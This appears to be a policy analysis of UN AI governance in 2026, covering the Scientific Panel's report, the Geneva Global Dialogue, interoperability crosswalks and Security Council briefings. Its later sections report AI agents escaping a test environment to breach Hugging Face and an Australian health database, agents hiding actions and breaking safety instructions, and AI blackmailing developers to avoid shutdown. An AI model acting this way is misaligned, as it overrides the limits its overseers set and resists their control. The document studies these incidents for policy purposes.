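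The dilemma leaves officials to decide what to do, and a government could misuse it to justify almost any restriction. Acting early also has drawbacks, including rules designed for technology that soon changes. One sensible response is to begin with measures that produce evidence and are easy to withdraw, such as compulsory incident reports or access for outside testers. Such measures would be useful even if the feared catastrophe proved impossible.

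The difference also does not correspond neatly to the one between present harm and future catastrophe. The Panel admits that existing studies give only snapshots of how individual conversations with AI might add up to a loss of shared reality or civic participation. Harm that accumulates slowly, as in Kasirzadeh's route to collapse, may be as hard to prove in time as a sudden disaster. The Panel also warns that policy based on existing economic research on AI, most of which comes from the United States and Europe, may not apply in developing countries, where two thirds of the world's workers live.

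### What the Panel admits it does not know

The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across an economy;
- what will happen to employment, especially for people starting their careers;
- how far AI increases the danger of biological or chemical attacks by non-state groups;
- how much energy, water and minerals AI consumes over its whole life cycle;
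- the effects of the global supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware;
- whether governance instruments work in practice;
- how AI affects culture, autonomy and society over time.

The Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, including laws, codes and standards, but little measurement of whether they reduce harm. Supporters of liability rules and supporters of limits on frontier models therefore both have little evidence that their proposals would work.

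The Panel's list of seven areas does not include loss of control, even though another chapter describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem. The seven areas are only examples, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the Panel considers the question settled. The omission is still odd, because few subjects in the report combine such high stakes with so little direct evidence.

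Some weapons risks are also outside the Panel's scope. The Panel interprets its non-military mandate as excluding chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but probably not whether a similar model helps an army do so.

### Common terms without an order of priority

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in the press release that the report puts inequalities in AI's benefits into "a shared scientific language for the first time". Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary, praises the report for replacing competing opinions with evidence-based agreement, and for not treating developing countries merely as recipients of technology.

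The best argument for this view is the Panel's use of *alignment*, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. The Panel lists bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control as alignment risks. It links sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A term once used mainly by people worried about superintelligence now also covers harm to identifiable families. Gebru and her colleagues would probably object to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", because it presents the machine as the agent. But the Panel also points to companies that design chatbots for engagement, and says that legal incentives are needed to make their systems safer.

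Other terms remain unclear. For example, the Panel uses "systemic risk" to describe both sycophancy and collusion and conflict among AI agents, without defining the phrase in either place. Officials already had to distinguish the EU's meaning from the International AI Safety Report's, and now they also have to work out what the Panel means in each case.

The Panel also does not rank the concerns or rate them on a common scale of severity, probability and reversibility. Delegates can each quote the passage that suits them. The press release made this easy, with Bengio warning of catastrophic harm and Gill of displaced workers and dependent communities. The Fudan commentary's list of recommended next steps begins with public computing power, data and independent assessment.

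The main exception is open models, where the Panel does set out the choice. A table comparing types of release shows that open-weight models give outsiders control but leave developers with almost no ability to prevent misuse, and that even closed models have insufficient protection. A minister who reads the table can see the trade-off between access and security. The Panel could compare other remedies in the same way and still leave the decision to governments. Officials with one budget for child protection, language data and model testing would then know more about what they give up by choosing one over another.

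The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report lists child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects of planned briefs. Loss of control was not on that list, but the Panel published a brief on it after the Hugging Face breach.

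## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva

The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report at the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. For two days, ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners gave their views on AI policy. They had no treaty or declaration to negotiate, so the most they could produce was a common understanding of the problems and some ideas for addressing them.

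### Attendance and agenda

Published attendance figures differ. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that all 193 member states took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The official count, in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is 163 delegations. Some of the difference may come from counting badges, since the head of the International Telecommunication Union told one session that she thought 170 countries had picked theirs up. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

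The organisers grouped the discussions under four themes:

1. AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural and technical implications;
2. the AI divide;
3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the interoperability of national rules;
4. human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Severe risk had no theme of its own and fitted best under the third. A United Nations programme note shows that the organisers built that theme from two items in the General Assembly's resolution, one on safe systems and the other on compatible rules. The moderators of both panels in that session asked mostly about compatible rules, so speakers spent much more time on how to connect national safeguards than on what the safeguards should prevent.

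António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, touched on all three framings in his opening speech. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for guaranteed access for developing countries. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, recalled the next day that he had also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them.

Organisations and governments had already sent in more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. If officials brought those preferences to Geneva, the topic they most wanted to discuss was not the main concern of most other participants.

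### Catastrophe, rights and development

The safety session on 7 July clearly showed the division among governments. Thirteen governments spoke, including those on the panels and co-chair Costa Rica, and none mentioned human extinction or used the word "catastrophic". Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations transcript and at one point turned "France" into "Friends", so the transcript is more reliable for the sense of a speech than for its exact wording.

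France came closest when its delegate said that companies were withdrawing some models because they were too dangerous to put in anyone's hands, and called for independent evaluation of models before release. The strongest warnings came from people who did not represent a government. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report said that nobody could still dismiss frontier risks as speculative, and that weak risk management could lead to "very serious and, yes, even catastrophic harms". A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, warned that AI agent failures could do severe damage before a person had time to intervene.

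Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, argued for giving priority to the spread of fakes and the doubt they cast on real footage. He said that the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" makes people think of catastrophic risk, although "the most widely distributed harm is already here". This is a mild version of the distraction argument, and it does not describe the session very well, because the governments there had hardly mentioned catastrophe.

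Several delegates stressed rights. Brazil's delegate said that trust in AI depends on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and listed the decisions at stake, including those on jobs, credit and public services. Lithuania promoted the Council of Europe's treaty, which it called the Vilnius Convention. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, had spoken about sexual deepfakes in the opening ceremony. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) quotes her as saying that 99% of deepfake content is sexual and 96% targets women and girls. The Panel's report gave 99% as the share of deepfake videos that target women and girls, so delegates were given two versions of the statistic in one week.

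For others the main concern was development. South Africa called its approach developmental, and Ethiopia said that compatible rules would mean little unless the AI divide narrowed. In the session on opportunities, Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, argued that poorer countries cannot even aspire to build AI the way large economies do. He wanted AI developed with their people in mind, new ways to power it, and reuse of the water it consumes. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

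Written statements suggest a sharper split over rights. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Turkey and Japan did not mention human rights. The post treats this as evidence that the rights-based approach divides governments. That is probably true of the blocs, but Japan's omission is weaker evidence, because Japan signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI in 2025 and may have used a short statement to cover other topics.

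Some speakers raised more than one concern. Within a few minutes, Bangladesh's delegate warned that AI systems are vulnerable to cyber threats and asked for binding legal obligations, action against algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and an equal voice for developing countries.

### The same words for different duties

Speakers meant different things by human control, which shows why nearly everyone in the safety session wanted common terms. Brazil said that humans must keep "final control", meaning control over decisions about people's rights and services. The lead writer of the safety report meant the ability to correct or stop an AI agent that behaves badly. A minister could endorse both speeches without noticing the difference, even though a clerk who reviews every refused loan provides only the first kind of control.

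An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The EU defines it largely by use, the United States relies on sector-specific and voluntary approaches, and some other countries require companies to register their algorithms. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one place and lightly regulated in another. She added that nobody has a legal duty to report incidents. California and the EU do have such rules, but she was right that a lesson from a failure in one country is not guaranteed to reach regulators elsewhere.

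Syed Ahmed of Infosys had the same trouble with "transparency", which he took to mean explainability in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) but logs and other evidence in the EU's AI Act. His reading of the texts is only partly right. The transcript gives the standard's number as 22982, probably a mistake for ISO/IEC 22989, the organisation's vocabulary of AI terms. That vocabulary defines a transparent system as one about which the relevant people can get appropriate information, and treats explainability as a separate property.

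The AI Act also separates logging from transparency, which Ahmed combined. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events in logs. Article 13, the Act's main transparency rule, requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. This rule is closer to explainability than Ahmed suggested. Article 50 uses "transparency" differently, to cover duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

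His practical point holds despite the correction, because a company that has matched the word "transparency" in two rulebooks still does not know which documents an inspector will ask for. Ahmed concluded that people have to go two or three levels below the principle and match individual *controls*, the specific things a company does to meet a requirement, such as keeping logs for six months.

### Minimal viable interoperability

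Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session with Finlay, said the world has enough AI principles and needs "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed *minimal viable interoperability*, a set of steps for governments to advance before the next Dialogue in 2027. Interoperability could matter, for example, when a hospital in one country wants to buy a diagnostic system that a developer in another country has already tested.

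| Step | What it would do for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Shared terminology | "Incident" or "audit" means the same in both countries |
| Comparable risk classes | The buyer's regulator can tell which of its own categories the system belongs in |
| Consistent documentation | The developer's file on data, tests and limits answers the questions the regulator asks |
| Interoperable incident reports | A misdiagnosis abroad reaches the regulator in a form it can use |
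| Multilingual evaluation | Someone has tested the system in the languages its patients speak |

*Mutual recognition* would come later. It means the buyer's country accepts the foreign test, audit or certificate without repeating the work. This could save a small health ministry a lot of money, but only if the foreign laboratory tested for the right things and the ministry has good reason to trust its results.

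Pakistan's delegate identified the weakness in this plan. He argued that safety depends on who defines it and in whose interest, and that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess". Most of the capacity to test AI is in the countries that build it. Recognition between a country with laboratories and one without would in practice be one-sided, with the poorer country accepting certificates it cannot check. Pakistan therefore wanted the capacity to evaluate AI to count as part of safety. This was the strongest link anyone in the session made between safety and the AI divide, and a government can accept it whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

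Speakers also disagreed about what interoperability means, mostly without acknowledging it. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ from country to country but work with an adapter. Leonardo Cervera Navas, an EU data protection official, preferred the example of aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. The first approach would leave national rules unchanged, while the second would replace part of them with common rules. Brazil insisted on keeping its right to regulate in its own way. Pakistan rejected any arrangement that would make the rules of a few countries binding on many others.

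Linking different national rules is usually enough for ordinary products. It is much less useful against severe risk. If one country tests models for help with biological weapons and its neighbour does not, the first country's rule has no counterpart to link to, and its residents can still download the neighbour's untested model. Preventing that would require a common minimum standard, as in aviation, and Pakistan's objection suggests that developing countries would accept one only if they had helped to write it.

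### Comparing frameworks clause by clause

The usual way to build an adapter is a *crosswalk*, a clause-by-clause comparison of two frameworks. In outline it works like this:

1. Analysts split each text into single requirements, so that a sentence with three duties becomes three entries.
2. They pair each requirement with its nearest counterpart in the other text.
3. They mark the pair as a full match, a partial match or a gap.
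4. For partial matches they record which way compliance runs, since meeting the stricter rule may satisfy the looser one but not the reverse.
5. They check what evidence each side accepts.

A small crosswalk of the incident rules in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice shows what the method can reveal.

| Point | California | EU code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies because a developer loses control of a model | Report | Report | Match |
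| Deadline for that report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 10 days | Partial: the European deadline satisfies both, except in an emergency |
| A model leads to a breach of fundamental rights | No duty | Report within 15 days | Gap |
| Recipient | State emergency office | European Commission | Different |

Yoichi Iida, the Japanese government adviser, described a larger exercise of this kind. Japan is comparing the G7's voluntary code for developers, known as the Hiroshima process, with the framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and is working most closely with Singapore. Iida said the analysts had found some gaps but many more points in common, and that social or cultural differences explained many of the gaps.

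That is encouraging, but the count depends on how finely the analysts divide the texts, and Iida's government launched one of the two frameworks. A crosswalk also cannot show what both texts lack, so if neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop, the comparison will not reveal that gap. Two codes may share a sentence while only one of them carries a penalty, so the fifth step and the law behind each clause matter more than the number of common points.

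Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the UN Panel, suggested adding joint work on specific technical problems. In one exercise, members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested language models with a common method, each country taking different languages, and compared results. The countries did not need to harmonise their laws first. She also warned that benchmark scores are of little use for judging agents, whose behaviour depends on the tools, data and safeguards that each user gives them, so countries would have to share evidence from actual use as well.

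Technical standards can spread much faster than legal ones. Ravin Thambapillai, who runs the software company Credal, told the session that the Model Context Protocol took about 18 months to become the global standard for connecting AI systems to other software. It spread because it solved a problem developers already had. But its designers had not included proper rules on what an AI system may do without permission, so engineers had to add them afterwards.

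### What the co-chairs reported

The permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the whole Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, gives the four areas in which they saw emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
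- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to make existing initiatives more coherent.

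None of the four explicitly includes catastrophic risk or loss of control. The first refers to risks without specifying them, the second is about the AI divide, and the third covers rights and one group of victims of near-term harm. The order is also close to what governments had asked for in the consultations.

The safety session shows how severe risks can be raised at the start of a discussion and left out at the end. Finlay opened it by calling for precautionary action on "the most severe risks" and for the most vulnerable groups, such as children. In their closing remarks, she and Bogantes covered evidence, shared baselines, independent testing, languages and incident reports, but neither mentioned severe risks. Gregory's appeal fared better, because Bogantes's list included deepfake safeguards and the integrity of information. So few governments had raised catastrophe that the co-chairs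 could hardly have reported agreement on it.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) gives a more general explanation: the breadth that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea, whose government co-hosted the summit where ministers promised to define thresholds for severe risk. The co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Participants at a closed meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's present mandate covers no session after the one in New York.

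### Civil society, the United States and China

Five civil-society coalitions published a joint assessment on 31 July. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they welcomed the Dialogue but complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say, that attention to human rights varied from theme to theme, and that governments and other participants rarely engaged directly. They also wanted the environment named on the next agenda, as an official of the UN Environment Programme had requested in the session on opportunities.

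Their complaint about visas was justified in at least one case. Geetha Raju, of an Indian research centre on responsible AI, was due to speak in the safety session about reporting AI incidents, but she could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague read her statement. Botswana, Togo, Oman and Iran were also on the speakers' list that morning but did not speak when the chairs called them. Only ten governments spoke, each for a few minutes, which left little room for discussion.

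The coalitions asked the co-chairs for a list of specific red lines, which no government in the safety session had proposed. The list includes biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It combines near-term and catastrophic harms, with human rights law as the common justification. Loss of control is missing, perhaps because it is an unintended outcome that a ban on uses would not cover.

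The coalitions claim support from the US-led General Assembly resolution of 2024. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it names no such systems and is not binding.

The United States took part only at working level, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. Her remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. This matches domestic policy, under which an executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, but rules out compulsory licensing. The US government therefore shares the concern about dangerous models but declines to discuss a common rule for them at the UN.

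China's position appears mainly in joint statements. One is from the Group of 77 and China, and another, which does not mention human rights either, is from a group on AI capacity-building led by China and Zambia. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the Dialogue "has called for" an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance. Individual speakers called for this, but the Dialogue did not adopt the call.

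Ten days later China hosted its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the closed meeting said the organization has no Western members and few African ones. They also said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously yet.

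### Testing "The Essential Convergence"

On the afternoon of 6 July, across the city from the Dialogue, the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, launched a much more optimistic 90-page report. The report, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), argues that major powers already agree on the gravest dangers of AI. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, names the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates in *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026).

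The think tank's four categories of extreme risk are much the same as those in the EU's code: cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Under cyberattacks it includes the danger that AI in nuclear early-warning systems leaves commanders too little time to think. The ICT4Peace Foundation says that governments call these risks existential, frontier or catastrophic, but largely share the same underlying concerns.

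Four texts that governments have adopted, or accepted as a way of complying with their laws, provide a rough test.

| Danger | EU code, 2025 | California, 2025 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Not among the severe risks | No |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Only as a way for a model to evade oversight | No |
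| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The evidence supports the claim fairly well for weapons and loss of control, but poorly for the other two. The think tank itself seems undecided on this point. The ICT4Peace Foundation describes a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would guard against "two ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, while the commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), another host, puts the number of ultimate risks at four.

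Even that evidence comes mostly from Western governments and their partners. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. China, India and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it names none of the four dangers. In the Dialogue's safety session, held the day after the launch, Brazil mentioned manipulation, and South Africa mentioned misinformation and cybersecurity. Neither mentioned weapons of mass destruction or a system escaping control, the two dangers the compact is meant to address. These short speeches indicate what each government considered worth saying, though they are not national policy.

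The examples in the GCSP commentary also differ in legal weight. The commentary groups Chinese and Emirati frameworks with what it describes as Brazilian and South Korean laws, European and Indian guidance, and American bills still under debate. A bill shows that some legislators are worried, which is much weaker evidence of convergence than a legal duty already in force.

"Existential," "frontier" and "extreme" risk mean different things. Only an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and "frontier" describes the model rather than the harm. Governments that agree to prevent "extreme" biological risk may still disagree about whether the duty begins at one death, 50 or a million.

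The compact would consist of minimum safeguards and a way of responding together, without a central regulator. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the think tank, said at the launch that countries could agree on a compute threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations and a register of dangerous incidents. He added that "all countries prefer evaluation before deployment". The American order does not quite support that claim, since access is voluntary and, as Tanner and colleagues point out, the order does not directly mention testing. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, called the proposal "a rather light form of regulation". That may help attract governments, but if developers can ignore the register, it will miss the incidents they most want to hide.

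The most original idea in the proposal is *demand-side governance*. Most existing rules apply to the companies that build advanced models, and few countries have such companies. But many countries have something those companies want, such as customers, public contracts, electricity or minerals, and could make safety tests a condition of access. This would give ministries in the global South a role in preventing catastrophe, which none of the earlier summits offered them.

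India and Brazil have real leverage, but a small economy acting alone has little, so smaller countries would have to bargain together. This leverage would do little about open-weight models, which can be used without being bought. A ministry that turned away an untested model would also go without its benefits, unless it could test the model itself or trust someone else's result.

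## The UN's response to frontier AI risk in autumn 2026

Governments said little about catastrophe at the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the platform of another company, Hugging Face. By September the mood had changed. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate, compared with five in 2022.

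UN bodies and national officials described such events as different kinds of problem. These descriptions have practical effects because they suggest what should be done next and who has the power to do it.

### Misalignment, intrusion or threat to peace

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the breach as a case of misalignment. It based this on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no human directed the agents' individual steps.

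The Panel offered two explanations for the breach, each calling for a different remedy. The default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, in which case stronger barriers around test systems should prevent a repeat. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stronger barriers would then only delay another breach, since a more capable agent might understand them and plan around them. A single breach cannot show which explanation is right, because agents would get through a weak barrier in either case. Their behavior after companies have fixed the barriers would be better evidence.

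The Panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but it did not recommend a remedy. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for pooling reports. But changes to how agents are trained must come from their developers, and only governments with authority over those developers can compel such changes.

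Fifteen US state attorneys general treated the breach as a possible violation of existing law. They demanded that evidence about it be preserved, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Their approach is close to that of Tucker and colleagues, who wanted governments to rely on ordinary corporate liability. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, later said the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Because the agents are not human, criminal prosecution would be difficult, as a court usually has to find that a person intended the act. A civil claim that a company was careless would be easier to bring.

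On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed a separate breach, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A headline beside iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) said that the agent had "infiltrated" a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. That word suggests an intruder or a spy, rather than the data-protection case suggested by "accessed". Either way, Australian authorities can investigate what happened on Australian systems, but they would need help from OpenAI or the US government to examine how the company trained and contained the agent.

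| Description | Remedy it suggests | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Changes in training, outside testing, layered safeguards | Developers, and governments with authority over them |
| Danger to human rights | Checks by companies, independent verification, red lines | Companies by choice; host governments by law |
| Threat to peace and security | Duties on every state, possibly sanctions | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes them |
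| Intrusion into a government system | Investigation, penalties, better protection of data | The government whose system it was |
| Breach of existing law | Court orders, compensation, prosecution | Prosecutors, regulators and injured parties |

Prosecutors and data regulators can act without a new international agreement, but usually only after the damage is done. In most countries, measures that apply before release, such as compulsory testing, require legislation or a treaty.

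### A human-rights office speaks of existential risk

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September that advanced AI was a possible existential risk to humanity and that "industry insiders" had the same worry, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). Without naming a system, he said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful".

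His choice of words was notable because his office deals mostly with people whose rights governments or companies have already violated. Since 2023, critics concerned with those people have said that talk of extinction serves technology companies. Türk instead used it to criticize the companies, complaining that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay in regulating it benefited the firms and their owners. In the same speech he asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Officials who work on discrimination can no longer assume that only people with opposing priorities raise existential risk.

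But he used the term inconsistently. On 7 September he meant a risk to humanity. A week later, in an open letter to governments and AI companies, he described the race for more powerful AI as a step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", as quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Every aspect of life could get worse without humanity dying out. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), rendered the phrase as risks to all aspects of *humanity's* life, which is closer to the stricter meaning.

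The letter's examples are also less extreme than the term suggests. Türk warned that failures of AI agents could paralyse vital services, cut communications, destabilise critical infrastructure and damage democratic institutions. These would be catastrophic, but a society could recover. He also spoke of irreversible change that would affect future generations, but the news accounts of his speech and letter don't include an argument for how an escaped agent would cause extinction. He relied on the industry insiders for that argument, though he was criticising their companies.

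Türk's proposed remedies combine the framings much better than his vocabulary does. He asked companies to carry out *human-rights due diligence*, a procedure from the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A company identifies how its business could harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports the results. Türk wanted this to include safety standards agreed across the industry, with independent monitoring inside each company. He also wanted it to cover harms that need attention now, including surveillance, disinformation and the transfer of essential services to AI platforms in ways that leave marginalised people worse off.

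The same procedure could therefore cover both a benefits system and an agent that might escape. Under the Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, or those that delay would make irreversible. These criteria give a human-rights office its own reason to take extinction seriously, one that does not depend on accepting longtermism or multiplying small probabilities by trillions of future lives. They do not establish how likely extinction is, and the principles are not legally binding.

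Türk placed a firmer responsibility on the governments of countries where leading AI companies are based. He said these governments should require careful conduct, hold companies to account and arrange independent checks of what AI agents can do. Evaluators would need technical skill and access to models, documents and test environments. Researchers worried about loss of control have asked for much the same access. Here Türk combines the existential-risk and near-term-harm framings, although his forecast of existential risk comes from others.

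The third framing is nearly absent. Reports of Türk's speech and letter mention no request for computing power or training for poorer countries. His human rights office may also have trouble persuading some of the governments that want that support, since the statement by the Group of 77 and China at the July Dialogue did not mention human rights. Türk can investigate, advise and write to companies, but he cannot fine them or demand their models.

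Secretary-General António Guterres stretched the term further shortly before the Assembly opened, when he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". Few people expect inequality to end humanity, though it can ruin lives and bring down governments. The list is effective as a political appeal because it gives governments with very different worries a common phrase, but it would be of little help to officials assessing existential risk.

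### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised a debate in September 2025 that ranged from autonomous weapons to disinformation. At that debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data.

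France argued that AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This matters legally because the Security Council can impose duties on every state once it identifies a threat to international peace. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every government to make its AI developers test whether their models could help people obtain such weapons.

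France's argument fits misuse better than loss of control, because an agent that escapes during a test has no hostile government or terrorist group behind it. The Security Council could still consider such cases. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had caused it deliberately. But the Council would have to agree that an escaped agent was dangerous enough to count as such a threat, and the United States or China could veto any binding measure.

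France had called a briefing, a format for hearing speakers, and it produced no binding measure. The table shows what four of the speakers wanted, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Main danger | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
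| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Advanced AI without meaningful human control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, including biological weapons; loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify promises, common tests, notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents do, more open-source tools |

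All four speakers wanted better information about incidents. Governments could act on this sooner than on the speakers' other proposals, because they would not have to agree about extinction first. The OECD already has a definition of an AI incident and a form for reporting one, so Bengio's proposal would mainly add wider acceptance and a shared system for sending reports. Delangue's proposal is the most demanding because it calls for full records. These would let outsiders see how an agent got around a safeguard, but they could also show attackers how to do it, so a reporting system would need rules on who may read them.

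OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, yet he gave the strongest warning against fear. He objected to stories that make AI sound human or borrow from science fiction, much as Gebru and colleagues had in 2023. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, which could give attackers an advantage over defenders, and a few companies and countries an advantage over the rest. This added a concern about people missing out on AI's benefits to a meeting about loss of control. He proposed more open-source AI, which would also benefit Hugging Face, since it hosts such models, but would make misuse harder to prevent.

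Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That test could be stricter than any law now in force. The UN Panel had written in July that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Together, the two statements would rule out building some systems today. The test's effect would depend on who judges the evidence, and it would change little if each company judged its own.

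Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easier to agree on, partly because existing law already covers much of it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 covers non-state groups. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it set out what developers should test for and when they should withhold a model.

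Bengio rejected the idea that companies cannot slow down because their rivals will not. He said "the race is not a law of nature" and described it as the product of the companies' own choices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also called for licences for frontier AI. The Panel he co-chairs may not recommend policies, so governments that dislike licensing could use his speech to question the Panel's neutrality. But if the scientists who know the evidence best had stayed silent, only three chief executives would have made recommendations.

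### Red lines and human control

Türk had asked governments to agree on red lines, which campaigners had been seeking for a year. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, who later became the Panel's other co-chair, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, signed it. They urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

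The call mentions engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. It warns that people will find it harder to exert *meaningful human control* over AI, but does not use the word "extinction". This wording lets a government support the call without taking a position on whether AI could kill everyone. Diplomats already knew the phrase "meaningful human control" from the talks on autonomous weapons, but its meaning is ambiguous. In those talks it usually concerns a person's part in a decision to attack, while for frontier AI it concerns whether people can correct or stop the system at all.

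A red line can apply to what people do with AI or to what AI systems do. For example, a ban on mass surveillance restricts the people who would carry it out, while a ban on models that copy themselves without permission requires developers to prevent behavior that perhaps nobody wanted.

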